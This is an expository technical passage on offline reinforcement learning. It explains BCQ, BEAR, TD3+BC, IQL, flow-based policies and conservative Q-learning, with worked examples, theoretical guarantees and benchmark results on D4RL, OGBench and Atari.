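Alongside their tests on Hopper, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ ("batch" is an older word for a fixed dataset), which restricts the maximum in the training target to actions that the dataset supports. Most later offline methods have the same aim, but they define support differently and enforce it more or less strictly. Staying close to the recorded actions keeps all these methods from overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions, but it may also make them miss better actions.

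### The rule for a table

With a table, an action counts as supported if the dataset $\mathcal{B}$ contains it in that same state. The target is the ordinary Q-learning target with a shorter list of actions:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')$$

In the earlier example, ordinary Q-learning stored 4.95 for the move into $s'$ because of its estimate for the untried action $b$. BCQ leaves $b$ off the list, so it stores 0.99 whatever the initial estimate for $b$.

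The rule can also improve on the data. Suppose one recording goes from state A to state C, takes the left exit and receives a reward of 0, while another goes from B to C, takes the right exit and receives 1. The data for C contain both exits, so the maximum value there is 1 and the move from A to C is worth 0.99. The learned policy joins the start of the first recording to the end of the second, which researchers call stitching. A policy that imitated the recordings would take each exit half the time.

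Fujimoto and colleagues proved that tabular BCQ finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. From any state in the dataset, this policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. The proof needs the usual step sizes and two further conditions:

- The environment is deterministic, so an action always has the same result in a given state.
- The dataset is coherent. If a recorded move leads to a state, the dataset also contains some action taken from that state, unless the episode ended there.

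Unlike Watkins and Dayan's theorem, this one doesn't require data on every action in every state. Complete episodes are always coherent. An episode that stops at a time limit may not be, because its last state can lack a recorded action, leaving the update no action to maximize over.

The first condition is harder to meet. One recorded try shows an action's immediate result in a deterministic environment, but in a random one the data must contain every outcome in its true proportion, which may take infinitely many tries.

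### Deep BCQ

A robot's sensors almost never give exactly the same readings twice, so each state in its log usually has just one recorded action. If BCQ applied the tabular rule literally, it would have no choice to make, and it would only estimate the value of the behaviour that produced the log. Deep BCQ therefore looks for actions similar to those in the data. To compute the target for a transition into $s'$, it takes four steps:

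1. A generative model proposes $n$ actions for $s'$ (ten in the experiments). The model is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each recorded action into a short random code and to rebuild the action from the code and the state. New random codes then produce actions like those recorded in similar states.
2. A perturbation network adjusts each proposal by at most $\Phi$ in each dimension, in whichever direction raises its value. This gives access to nearby actions without drawing a huge number of proposals.
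3. Two target Q-networks score each adjusted action $a_i$, and BCQ combines the scores:

$$\lambda \min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i) + (1-\lambda)\max_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.75$$

4. The target is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest combined score.

Setting $\lambda = 1$ would give the clipped double Q-learning of TD3. With $\lambda = 0.75$, an action that the two networks score at 10 and 6 gets a combined score of 7, while one that both score at 8 gets 8. Both actions have an average score of 8, so BCQ penalises disagreement between the networks, which tends to be larger where data are scarce.

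The values of $n$ and $\Phi$ determine how far BCQ can move from the data. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, the agent takes the single action sampled from the generative model, so it imitates the behaviour policy. As $n$ grows to infinity and $\Phi$ covers the whole range of actions, BCQ becomes ordinary Q-learning. The effect of $n$ depends on how common the good actions are. If the behaviour policy took an action 1% of the time and the model reproduces that frequency, ten samples have about a 10% chance of including the action, while 100 samples have about a 63% chance.

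When Fujimoto and colleagues increased $\Phi$ on expert data, scores clearly fell and the value estimates became less stable. Expert data are the hardest test for a loose constraint because they contain few mistakes for the critic to learn from. A larger $\Phi$ may be worthwhile on more exploratory data.

### Results on simulated robots

The full comparison used three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) and four kinds of data. Three kinds came from the tests described earlier: a noisy training buffer, a buffer shared with a learning agent, and expert recordings. The fourth, called imperfect demonstrations, had only 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions.

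BCQ was the only method to match or beat the behaviour policy on all four kinds of data, and it used the same hyperparameters throughout. Its value estimates stayed stable, while those of DDPG and a DQN with discretised actions did not. Imitation methods did poorly on the imperfect demonstrations, but BCQ did much better than the noisy demonstrator, so it had learned to separate good actions from random ones.

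Behavioural cloning (BC), which trains a network to predict the recorded action and ignores rewards, beat BCQ on the expert data. This is unsurprising, since an expert's actions leave little to improve and departing from them is risky. But cloning would be useless on data from a purely random policy, whereas BCQ, like DDPG, learned well from the random data on the pendulum and the two-joint arm.

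BCQ's stability also depended on its hyperparameters. In the shared-buffer test on HalfCheetah, slight changes to them sometimes made the value estimates unstable after 750,000 or more updates. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the generative model had started to produce actions unlike those in the data. The agent still performed well, probably because it was partly imitating the data.

"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" also tests an alternative that looks more natural, in which the policy chooses the action on which an ensemble of 4 or 10 Q-networks agrees most. On Hopper's expert data this stabilised the values, but the networks can agree on actions that the data do not contain, and the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and scored worse than BCQ.

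### Discrete BCQ and the 2019 Atari benchmark

With a short list of actions, such as joystick positions, BCQ needs neither sampling nor a perturbation network. A second network $G(a|s)$ estimates how likely the behaviour policy was to take each action, and the maximum considers only actions that pass a threshold:

$$\frac{G(a|s)}{\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a|s)} > \tau$$

If the probabilities in a state are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, their ratios to the largest are 1, 0.42, 0.17 and 0.08. At $\tau = 0.3$, which the experiments used, the first two actions remain. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives ordinary Q-learning, and values close to 1 give imitation.

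Fujimoto and colleagues tested this version on nine games in their 2019 Atari benchmark, where DQN, QR-DQN and REM had all done poorly. Most existing algorithms did worse than both the online DQN and the behaviour policy, a noisier version of that DQN that collected the data. One of these algorithms was KL-Control, an offline method that penalises actions the behaviour policy was unlikely to take. It often started well and then collapsed as its value estimates diverged downwards. It did well in *Enduro* and *Seaquest*, where its estimates stayed stable.

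Discrete BCQ beat every other offline method in all nine games, but in most it only matched the online DQN, which is the behaviour policy without the added noise. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that BCQ trained on data with little exploration was closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning.

The threshold probably explains much of this. The behaviour policy usually took a random action one time in five, so with 18 actions its preferred action has a probability of about 0.81 and each of the others about 0.011, a ratio of 0.014. If $G$ learned these probabilities exactly, only one action would pass a threshold of 0.3 in each state, and the Q-values would never affect the choice. Lowering $\tau$ below 0.014 would admit all 18 actions. In practice, $G$ blurs similar states together, so more than one action can pass. But when data come from one policy with uniform random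 exploration, the frequencies of the rare actions are little help in identifying which of them the learner can evaluate reliably.

### BEAR: constraining the support

A method that stays close to the behaviour policy's probabilities will rarely choose an action that the policy took 5% of the time, even if the data clearly show that it was better. Aviral Kumar and colleagues proposed a looser restriction in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019). Their algorithm, BEAR, lets the actor give any probability to actions within the support of the data, meaning those that the behaviour policy took with reasonable probability.

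BEAR enforces this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. It compares actions drawn from the actor with actions drawn from a model of the data, so it doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities. Kumar and colleagues found that when MMD was computed from few samples, the actor was about as far from the behaviour policy as from a uniform policy over the same support, so the measure depends more on which actions occur than on how often they occur. The actor maximises the lowest estimate from several Q-networks, and BEAR automatically adjusts the weight of a penalty on the MMD to keep it below a limit.

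MMD only approximates a constraint on support, and BEAR did badly on some later tests. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) lists a score of 0 for BEAR on all three tasks with a robot arm in a kitchen, where behavioural cloning averaged about 51.

### TD3+BC: an imitation term for the actor

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little they could change in an online algorithm to make it work offline. Their answer, TD3+BC, keeps TD3's critics and adds one term to the actor's objective:

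$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\right]$$

The first term pulls the actor towards high values, and the second pulls it back towards the recorded action $a$. For a single motor, if $Q$ rises with slope $g$ near $a$, the best action is $a + \lambda g/2$. With $a = 0.2$, $g = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 1$, the actor chooses 0.5. If an error in the critic makes the slope ten times steeper, the best action becomes 3.2, which is outside a motor's normal range. The strength of the constraint depends on the scale of the Q-values, so implementations usually divide the first term by the average size of $Q$.

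The only other change was to normalise each feature of the state across the dataset. TD3+BC matched the best offline algorithms of its time on D4RL's walking and running tasks in less than half the computing time. When Fujimoto and Gu removed the smaller implementation changes from two of those algorithms, CQL and Fisher-BRC, the algorithms' scores fell sharply on many tasks. Tuning such details normally requires running the policy in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

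Squared distance works badly when the data contains more than one way of doing a task. Suppose half the recordings steer around an obstacle at −1 and half at +1. The average squared distance from the recorded actions is 2 at −1 or +1, but 1 at 0. The imitation term therefore favours steering straight into the obstacle, which none of the recordings do.

Fujimoto and Gu also found a problem they couldn't solve. They ran each trained policy for ten episodes, and the worst episode often scored far below the average. The average also changed a lot between evaluations near the end of training, so the result depended on when they stopped training. This happened with every offline algorithm they tried, including their own, but not with TD3 trained online. They suspected that the policies generalised poorly to states missing from the data.

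### Implicit Q-learning: no queries about unseen actions

BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC still evaluate the critic on actions that may not be in the dataset, although these are usually close to recorded ones. Kostrikov and colleagues' implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains its values only on recorded state-action pairs. It therefore has to estimate the value of the best available action without computing a maximum over actions.

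One option is to learn the value of the behaviour policy with SARSA, then use it in a single round of policy improvement. But stitching requires improvements at later states to change the values of earlier states, and this method doesn't allow that.

IQL instead uses an expectile, a generalisation of the average. The average of some numbers is the value $m$ that minimises the sum of squared errors. The $\tau$-expectile minimises a lopsided version, which weights the error by $\tau$ for numbers above $m$ and by $1-\tau$ for numbers below it:

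$$L_2^\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = x - m$$

Suppose four recorded actions in one state have the values 0, 0, 0 and 10. At the minimum, the pull upwards from the 10 equals the pull downwards from the three zeros:

$$\tau\,(10 - m) = 3\,(1-\tau)\,m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{10\,\tau}{3 - 2\tau}$$

| $\tau$ | Expectile of 0, 0, 0, 10 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.4 |
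| 0.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 |

At $\tau = 0.5$ the expectile is the ordinary average, which corresponds to SARSA. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the largest value in the data, and Kostrikov and colleagues proved that IQL then approaches the optimal values among recorded actions. The expectile converges slowly if good actions are rare. If one action is worth 10 and 99 others are worth 0, it is only 0.83 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 5 at $\tau = 0.99$.

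IQL trains two functions. $V(s)$ is the expectile of $Q(s,a)$ over the recorded actions, and $Q$ learns from $V$ with an ordinary squared error:

$$V \text{ minimises } \mathbb{E}\big[L_2^\tau(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big], \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s')$$

A separate step then extracts a policy by advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which is behavioural cloning with each recorded action weighted by $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$, capped at 100. At $\beta = 3$, an action whose Q-value is one above $V$ counts about 20 times as much as an action whose Q-value equals $V$. The policy does not affect value learning, so IQL has no loop in which an actor exploits its critic's errors.

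Kostrikov and colleagues compared IQL with other methods on D4RL. The scores below are averages per task:

| Method | 9 walking and running tasks | 6 AntMaze tasks | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 52 | 17 | 10 minutes |
| One-step improvement on SARSA values | 76 | 21 | about 20 minutes |
| TD3+BC | 75 | 27 | 20 minutes |
| CQL | 78 | 51 | 80 minutes |
| IQL | 77 | 63 | 20 minutes |

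The walking and running datasets contain many nearly optimal recordings, so even one round of improvement works well. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The medium and large mazes have few or no recordings of a good complete route, so the learner must stitch together parts of different recordings. IQL used $\tau = 0.9$ on AntMaze and 0.7 on the walking and running tasks, and its AntMaze scores improved with larger values of $\tau$.

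### Mistaking luck for skill

A large expectile is appropriate if the returns 0, 0, 0 and 10 come from four different actions, because the agent can choose the action that gave 10. If all four returns come from the same action in a random environment, that action's expected return is 2.5. The expectile at $\tau = 0.9$ is 7.5, so the agent would choose this action over one that always gives 5.

Kostrikov and colleagues gave IQL two functions because fitting an expectile directly to the target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ would count a lucky transition as evidence of a good action. IQL first fits $Q$ with a squared error, which averages over the environment's randomness, so the gamble's Q-value is 2.5. It then fits $V$ as an expectile over the Q-values of the actions in the data. If the data contain the gamble and the safe action equally often, $V$ is 4.75 at $\tau = 0.9$.

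The averaging works only if the dataset contains enough similar attempts. If it contains only one attempt, and it succeeded by luck, IQL overrates that action just as ordinary Q-learning would, even though IQL never evaluates an unseen action. BCQ has the same weakness, which is why its guarantee covers only deterministic environments. In logs from hospitals or markets, where each situation is nearly unique and outcomes are noisy, this overestimation may be a larger risk than actions missing from the data.

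$\tau$ controls how strongly IQL favours such accidents. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a $\tau$ of 0.7 balances the use of the best recorded actions against the noise in a finite sample. In an ablation in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting $\tau$ too high lowered IQL's total return by 16.2%. Noise may not be the only cause, because a large $\tau$ also makes the regression harder to fit.

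Goal-reaching methods can have a worse version of the problem. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) note in *OGBench* that many of these methods exploit the structure of distances between states by assuming that the environment is deterministic, and so overestimate their chances of reaching the goal in random environments. Park and colleagues add that virtually any real environment is effectively random, since the agent doesn't observe everything that matters.

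### Getting a policy out of the values

Because IQL learns the value function separately from the policy, researchers can test which of the two limits performance. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Seohong Park and colleagues trained value functions with IQL, SARSA and a contrastive method, and extracted policies from each in three ways. The first was AWR, as in IQL. The second, DDPG+BC, follows the gradient of $Q$ with an imitation penalty, much like TD3+BC. The third draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest value, much like BCQ. They also varied the amount of data separately for the value function and the policy, and did 15,488 runs in total.

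The extraction method often affected performance more than the value-learning method did. DDPG+BC did as well as AWR or better in 15 of 16 settings. On a walking task with diverse exploratory data, the same IQL values scored 99 with AWR, 140 with sampling and 191 with DDPG+BC. The main exception was a large AntMaze, where value learning mattered more because rewards were rare and the routes were long.

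Park and colleagues give three reasons for AWR's weakness:

- AWR can only average recorded actions, whereas DDPG+BC can move a little beyond them in the direction in which the value rises.
- A few transitions can dominate the training. Without a cap, a transition with weight $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^2$, so the policy overfits.
- All the weights are positive, so AWR raises the probability of bad recorded actions as well as good ones. A flexible network can memorise every pair in a small dataset and end up imitating it without regard to value.

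This result partly weakens the case for never querying unseen actions. Keeping them out of the value targets prevents errors from feeding back into those targets, but the policy step seems to benefit from limited use of actions outside the data. The study covers only methods that train values separately from the policy, so it doesn't show that value learning is solved for actor-critic methods.

They also measured how closely IQL policies matched an expert on six D4RL tasks while the agents continued to learn online. In many of the tasks, the match improved in states the agents visited but barely changed in states from the dataset, including held-out ones. This supports their conclusion about poor generalisation, since the offline policies already seemed about as good as they could be in familiar states. Datasets with wider coverage helped, even when they contained more suboptimal actions.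 A one-line change that moves each chosen action slightly in the direction that raises $Q$ when the agent acts also helped.

### Rankings on current benchmarks

By 2025, researchers regarded many D4RL tasks as saturated. Park, Frans and colleagues built OGBench for goal-reaching, with longer tasks and a version with ordinary rewards. Most comparisons use 50 of these tasks, which involve moving through mazes, dribbling a ball, stacking cubes and solving puzzles with a robot arm. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) describes the datasets as highly suboptimal because they combine recordings of policies that were pursuing other, random goals. Cloning the recorded behavior therefore achieves very little.

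*Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) compares ten methods on the 50 tasks. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of four of these methods in seven of the ten task groups, and their averages over all ten groups. ReBRAC is a tuned successor to TD3+BC that also applies an imitation penalty in the critic's target.

| Task group | Cloning | IQL | ReBRAC | FQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
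| Four-legged robot, large maze | 11 | 53 | 81 | 79 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0 | 4 | 26 | 9 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 2 | 33 | 22 | 58 |
| Four-legged robot with a ball | 1 | 8 | 0 | 60 |
| One cube | 5 | 83 | 91 | 96 |
| Two cubes | 2 | 7 | 12 | 29 |
| Scene with several objects | 5 | 28 | 41 | 56 |
| Average of all ten groups | 3 | 23 | 31 | 44 |

FQL (flow Q-learning) addresses the obstacle problem in TD3+BC. It trains a flow policy purely to imitate the data. A second network learns to turn the same random noise $z$ into an action in one step instead of many small ones, while maximising $Q$ and staying near the flow policy's output:

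$$\min_\omega \; \mathbb{E}\left[-Q(s,\mu_\omega(s,z)) + \alpha\,\|\mu_\omega(s,z) - \mu_\theta(s,z)\|^2\right]$$

If the flow policy maps one value of $z$ to −1 and another to +1, the penalty pulls the output for each value towards its own action rather than towards 0. Two other methods in the comparison differ from FQL only in how they extract the policy. Weighted cloning of the flow policy averaged 16%, and training the flow policy directly through all its small steps averaged 29%, which supports the earlier finding on extraction.

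Newer methods have outperformed FQL. BFQ, a one-step flow method from *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), averaged 68 on six OGBench tasks, compared with 47 for FQL. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method, ALBUM, averaged about 64 on the scene tasks with a simple Gaussian policy, compared with about 56 for FQL. Better value learning can therefore make up for a simpler policy.

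The best published average in the comparisons covered here belongs to the TD3+BC family. Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026), in *ReBRAC-v2*, averaged 74.8 over the ten task groups, against 52.3 for the next-best method, and ranked first in eight of them. On D4RL's AntMaze tasks, where TD3+BC had scored 27, they averaged 90.2. (The dataset versions may differ, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main reason.) Their actor is a normalising flow, an invertible network that can compute the exact probability of any recorded action, and the imitation term combines that probability with two distance penalties. Their other main changes are:

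- a 100,000-update warm-up of the actor by imitation alone, then 200,000 updates of the critic with the actor frozen
- four critics that predict a distribution over value bins, with the average of the four in the target and the lowest in the actor's objective
- a search when the agent acts, which draws 32 actions from the actor, moves each by two small steps up the gradient of $Q$ and takes the best

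That last step closely resembles what BCQ did in 2019, but uses the gradient instead of a perturbation network. ReBRAC-v2 also drops the imitation penalty from the critic's target, where it had made little difference in the original ReBRAC.

The ranking should be read with some caution. Tarasov and Katzschmann tried about 600 configurations on six OGBench tasks before fixing their design, then chose two imitation coefficients per environment from a grid of 16 combinations. Every comparison of this kind also involves tuning by running policies in the simulator. Some go further. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) reports its own method's results at each run's best evaluation, which someone with only logged data could not identify. Its cube-stacking results do confirm that IQL has fallen far behind. On four of the tasks with two cubes, IQL averaged 8%, FQL about 35%, and Value Flows, a method that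 learns the distribution of returns, about 79%.

### Choosing a constraint and checking its strength

Behavioural cloning is the natural method to try first, because it takes little compute and is hard to beat on expert data. On mixed data, the choice of method depends on whether the task needs stitching, which means combining parts of different recordings. If many recordings are good from start to finish, one round of policy improvement on SARSA values may be enough. If the good routes are split across recordings, the method has to bootstrap over many steps, as IQL with a high $\tau$ or an actor-critic with an imitation term does. If the data contain several distinct ways of solving the task, a flow policy suits them better than a squared-distance penalty. For problems with a few discrete actions, discrete BCQ is the simplest choice.

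IQL is still a good choice when value estimates keep diverging, because its targets use only actions in the data. On current evidence, DDPG+BC is a better way than AWR to extract a policy from IQL's values when the action space is continuous. In a noisy environment, it is safer to start with a moderate $\tau$ and raise it only if the scores improve.

Every method needs its constraint tuned to the dataset, and the suitable strength depends mainly on how suboptimal the data are. These are the settings to change:

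| Method | What it restricts | To loosen it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BCQ | Actions come from a model of the data, with small adjustments | Raise $n$ or $\Phi$ |
| Discrete BCQ | Actions must pass a relative probability threshold | Lower $\tau$ |
| BEAR | The actor's samples must lie near the data's support | Raise the distance limit |
| TD3+BC | The actor pays for distance from the recorded action | Raise $\lambda$ |
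| FQL | The actor pays for distance from a cloned flow policy | Lower $\alpha$ |
| IQL | Values train only on recorded actions, and the policy copies the better ones | Raise $\tau$ or $\beta$ |

A constraint is probably too tight if the value estimates are stable and plausible but the policy scores no better than behavior cloning, even though some episodes in the data are clearly better than others. Discrete BCQ on Atari fitted this pattern. Other signs are easy to log before running the policy. In discrete BCQ, an average of only about one action per state may pass the threshold. In TD3+BC, the actor may reproduce the recorded actions almost exactly, and in IQL, nearly all the cloning weights may be close to 1.

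A constraint is too loose if the largest $|Q|$ exceeds its largest possible value or the actor drifts steadily away from the recorded actions. With AWR, the warning sign is that a few weights dominate the batch, which reduces the effective batch size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. In a batch of 256 transitions, if one has the maximum weight of 100 and the rest have weight 1, the effective size is only about 12.

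These checks narrow the range of sensible settings, but they don't show which setting gives the best policy. Scores can swing between evaluations late in training, so one good test run of the final policy is weak evidence too. If any testing in the environment is possible, it is worth running several checkpoints for several episodes each and looking at the worst episodes as well as the average.

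## Lowering the values of unsupported actions: conservative Q-learning

BCQ and its successors restrict which actions the policy or the target can use, whereas conservative Q-learning (CQL) lets the policy choose any action and changes the values instead. It adds a penalty to the critic's loss that lowers the values of actions the data don't support, so a policy trained to choose high-value actions is unlikely to pick them. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced CQL as an addition of about 20 lines of code to SAC or QR-DQN. Unlike BCQ and BEAR, it needs no separate model of the behaviour policy. However, the penalty also lowers the values of good actions that are rare in the data, and much of the later work on CQL concerns how strong the penalty should be.

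### Pushing down and pushing up

A direct way to stop overestimation is to add the average Q-value itself to the loss, so that each gradient step pushes some values down. For each state in the dataset, CQL takes this average over actions drawn from a distribution $\mu(a|s)$, usually one that favours actions with high estimates. It then subtracts the average over the recorded actions, which pushes their values back up:

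$$\min_Q \;\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}\,[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The last term is the usual squared TD error with target $y$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\alpha = 0$, the objective is the ordinary critic loss.

With a table, the minimum has a simple form. Let $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ be the share of the records in state $s$ that contain action $a$. The part of the loss that depends on one entry is

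$$\alpha\,\big(\mu(a|s) - \pi_\beta(a|s)\big)\,Q(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi_\beta(a|s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2$$

Setting its derivative to zero and dividing by $\pi_\beta$ gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

So CQL computes the usual target and then adjusts it. The value falls if $\mu$ picks the action more often than the data do, and rises if $\mu$ picks it less often. Suppose the data contain one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while $\mu$ picks each half the time and $\alpha = 1$:

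| | Common action | Rare action | Average under $\mu$ | Average under the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share in the data, $\pi_\beta$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| Share under $\mu$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Adjustment with both terms | +0.44 | −4.00 | −1.78 | 0 |
| Adjustment with only the push down | −0.56 | −5.00 | −2.78 | −1.00 |

If both actions have a target of 10, CQL learns a value of 10.44 for the common one and 6 for the rare one. The common action's value is too high, but the average value under $\mu$ is too low. In general, the average adjustment under the data is zero. The average adjustment under $\mu$ is $-\alpha\sum_a(\mu-\pi_\beta)^2/\pi_\beta$, which is negative unless $\mu=\pi_\beta$.

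The adjustment enters every backup, so it accumulates. If an average of −1.78 recurred in every state, the total at $\gamma = 0.99$ would be −178, which is larger in magnitude than any return that clipped rewards allow. The adjustment is also in units of reward, so multiplying every reward by ten makes the same $\alpha$ a tenth as strong relative to the values. An $\alpha$ from one task therefore doesn't carry over to another with a different reward scale.

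### What the theory guarantees

If $\mu$ is the policy $\pi$ being evaluated, Kumar and colleagues proved that CQL's estimate of the policy's value is at or below the true value in every state in the dataset. This guarantee applies to the average over the actions the policy would take, but not necessarily to each action, as the 10.44 above illustrates. Using only the push down gives a lower bound for every action, but makes the estimates lower than necessary.

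With exact averages over the environment's randomness, any $\alpha$ above 0 is enough. With a finite dataset, a few lucky outcomes can raise the targets, and the penalty has to outweigh them. The bound then holds with high probability if

$$\alpha > \frac{C R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}\;D(s)}, \qquad D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of records from state $s$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $C$ depends on how random the environment is. Quadrupling the data in every state halves the required $\alpha$.

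$D(s)$ is the average adjustment from before, 1.78 in the example. It shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the behaviour policy, and the required $\alpha$ then grows without limit. CQL therefore gives little protection against lucky results from recorded actions. If a state has only one record and the policy takes the recorded action, the adjustment is zero, so CQL overrates a lucky result just as IQL does.

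The proof rests on several other assumptions:

- Every action appears at least occasionally in every recorded state. If an action never appears, the squared error doesn't include it, so the push down lowers its value without limit.
- The Q-function is a table. Kumar and colleagues extended the result to linear approximators and to networks that take one small gradient step at a time, each with its own minimum $\alpha$. They left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.
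- The policy is fixed. If it changes during learning, the bound survives only if the policy changes slowly compared with the Q-function. For this reason they set the actor's learning rate to a tenth of the critic's.

Another theorem connects CQL to the policy constraints it seems to avoid. The policy that maximises CQL's values is the one that maximises

$$\text{return in an environment built from the data} \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\,[D(s)]$$

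where the average of $D(s)$ runs over the states this policy would visit. CQL thus charges the policy for differing from the data, much as TD3+BC does. But TD3+BC's charge applies only to the action at hand, whereas CQL passes it back through the Bellman updates, so an action also loses value if it leads to states where the policy must depart from the data. Kumar and colleagues used this form to prove that the learned policy is at worst slightly worse than the behaviour policy, by a margin that shrinks as the data grow.

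### The log-sum-exp form

Evaluating each new policy fully before improving it would be slow. CQL instead chooses, at each update, the $\mu$ that makes the push-down term largest, with a bonus for keeping $\mu$ spread out. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the penalty for a state becomes

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

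The first part is a soft maximum, slightly above the largest Q-value. In the earlier offline example, a state's data contained only action $a$, worth 1, while the network estimated 5 for the untried action $b$. The soft maximum is $\log(e^1+e^5) = 5.02$, so the bracket is 4.02, and 98% of the downward push falls on $b$. Once the value of $b$ has dropped to −3, the bracket is 0.02 and only 2% of the push falls on $b$. The penalty therefore acts mainly on actions that might have the highest Q-value. It never reaches zero, so if the Q-values were stored in a table, the value of $b$ would keep falling throughout training, but more and more slowly.

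With a few discrete actions, the algorithm computes the sum exactly. With continuous actions it estimates the sum from samples, and Kumar and colleagues drew ten random actions and ten from the current policy for each state. These estimates are noisy when a robot has many joints. The variant CQL(ρ), which uses the previous policy in place of a uniform distribution, trained more stably on a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. But it did far worse in AntMaze, succeeding about 5% of the time in the medium mazes, compared with 54–61% for the standard form.

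Kumar and colleagues also proved that, for large enough $\alpha$, CQL makes the difference between the average value of the recorded actions and that of $\mu$'s actions larger than it really is, a property they call "gap-expanding". In the example with two targets of 10, the true difference is 0 and CQL's is 1.78. The extra gap leaves a margin for error, so if the network's generalisation then raised the rare action's value by 3, to 9, it would still be below the common action's 10.44.

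"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compares the critics of CQL and BEAR on Hopper's expert data, checking the values of the recorded actions against the best of several random ones. In BEAR's critic, the best random action had the higher value throughout training, the gap grew, and the policy's performance eventually deteriorated. BEAR restricts the policy but does nothing to stop its critic from overrating other actions. CQL's critic generally gave the recorded actions higher values, and its policy didn't collapse after the same number of steps.

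### The 2020 results

The clearest evidence for the lower bound is a comparison between each method's predicted value for its own policy and the return that policy actually earned. The table gives the prediction minus the true value on three Hopper datasets. The ensembles take the lowest estimate from several Q-networks, an extension of the clipped double estimate in TD3:

| Method | Medium | Mixed | Medium and expert |
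| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of 2 | +26 trillion | +15 million | +3.7 million |
| Ensemble of 20 | +885,000 | +2,470 | +24,050 |
| BEAR | +4.3 | +1,399 | +65.9 |
| CQL, push down only | −156.7 | −22.9 | −151.4 |
| CQL | −7.5 | −10.9 | −43.2 |

Even twenty networks can all overestimate the values of the same actions when those actions are missing from the data. BEAR's estimate was more accurate than CQL's on the medium data, which came from a single policy, but it was far too high on the mixed data. Removing the CQL term that raises the values of actions in the data reduced the return on the medium data from 1,866 to 1,028.

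CQL's advantage in scores was concentrated in datasets that combine several policies. On data from a single policy it roughly matched the best earlier method. The table gives D4RL scores:

| Dataset | CQL | Best earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, random and expert | 92.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 110.5 | 11.1 |
| Walker2d, random and expert | 91.1 | 2.7 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 46.2 | 45.9 |
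| Hopper, mixed | 48.6 | 25.3 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 26.7 | 11.3 |

The earlier methods were behavioural cloning, SAC, BEAR and two versions of BRAC, which penalises divergence from a model of the behaviour policy. For Walker2d, each of the five has the same published score on the mixed data as on the medium-expert data, so one row is probably a copying error. Constraining the policy to stay close to the whole dataset works poorly when much of the data is random play, which is probably why the gap was so large on the random-expert data.

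Kumar and colleagues trained CQL on small samples of the data that Agarwal and colleagues had recorded while training a DQN on Atari games. With 1% of the data, about 500,000 transitions per game, CQL scored 14,012 on *Q\*bert*, compared with 384 for QR-DQN and 343 for REM. On *Breakout* it scored 61, and the better of the other two scored 11. With 10% of the data, CQL's advantage was smaller, and it scored below REM on *Seaquest* and below QR-DQN on *Asterix*. CQL's *Asterix* score fell from 592 with 1% of the data to 156 with 10%, but the penalty strength $\alpha$ also changed, from 4 to 1, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

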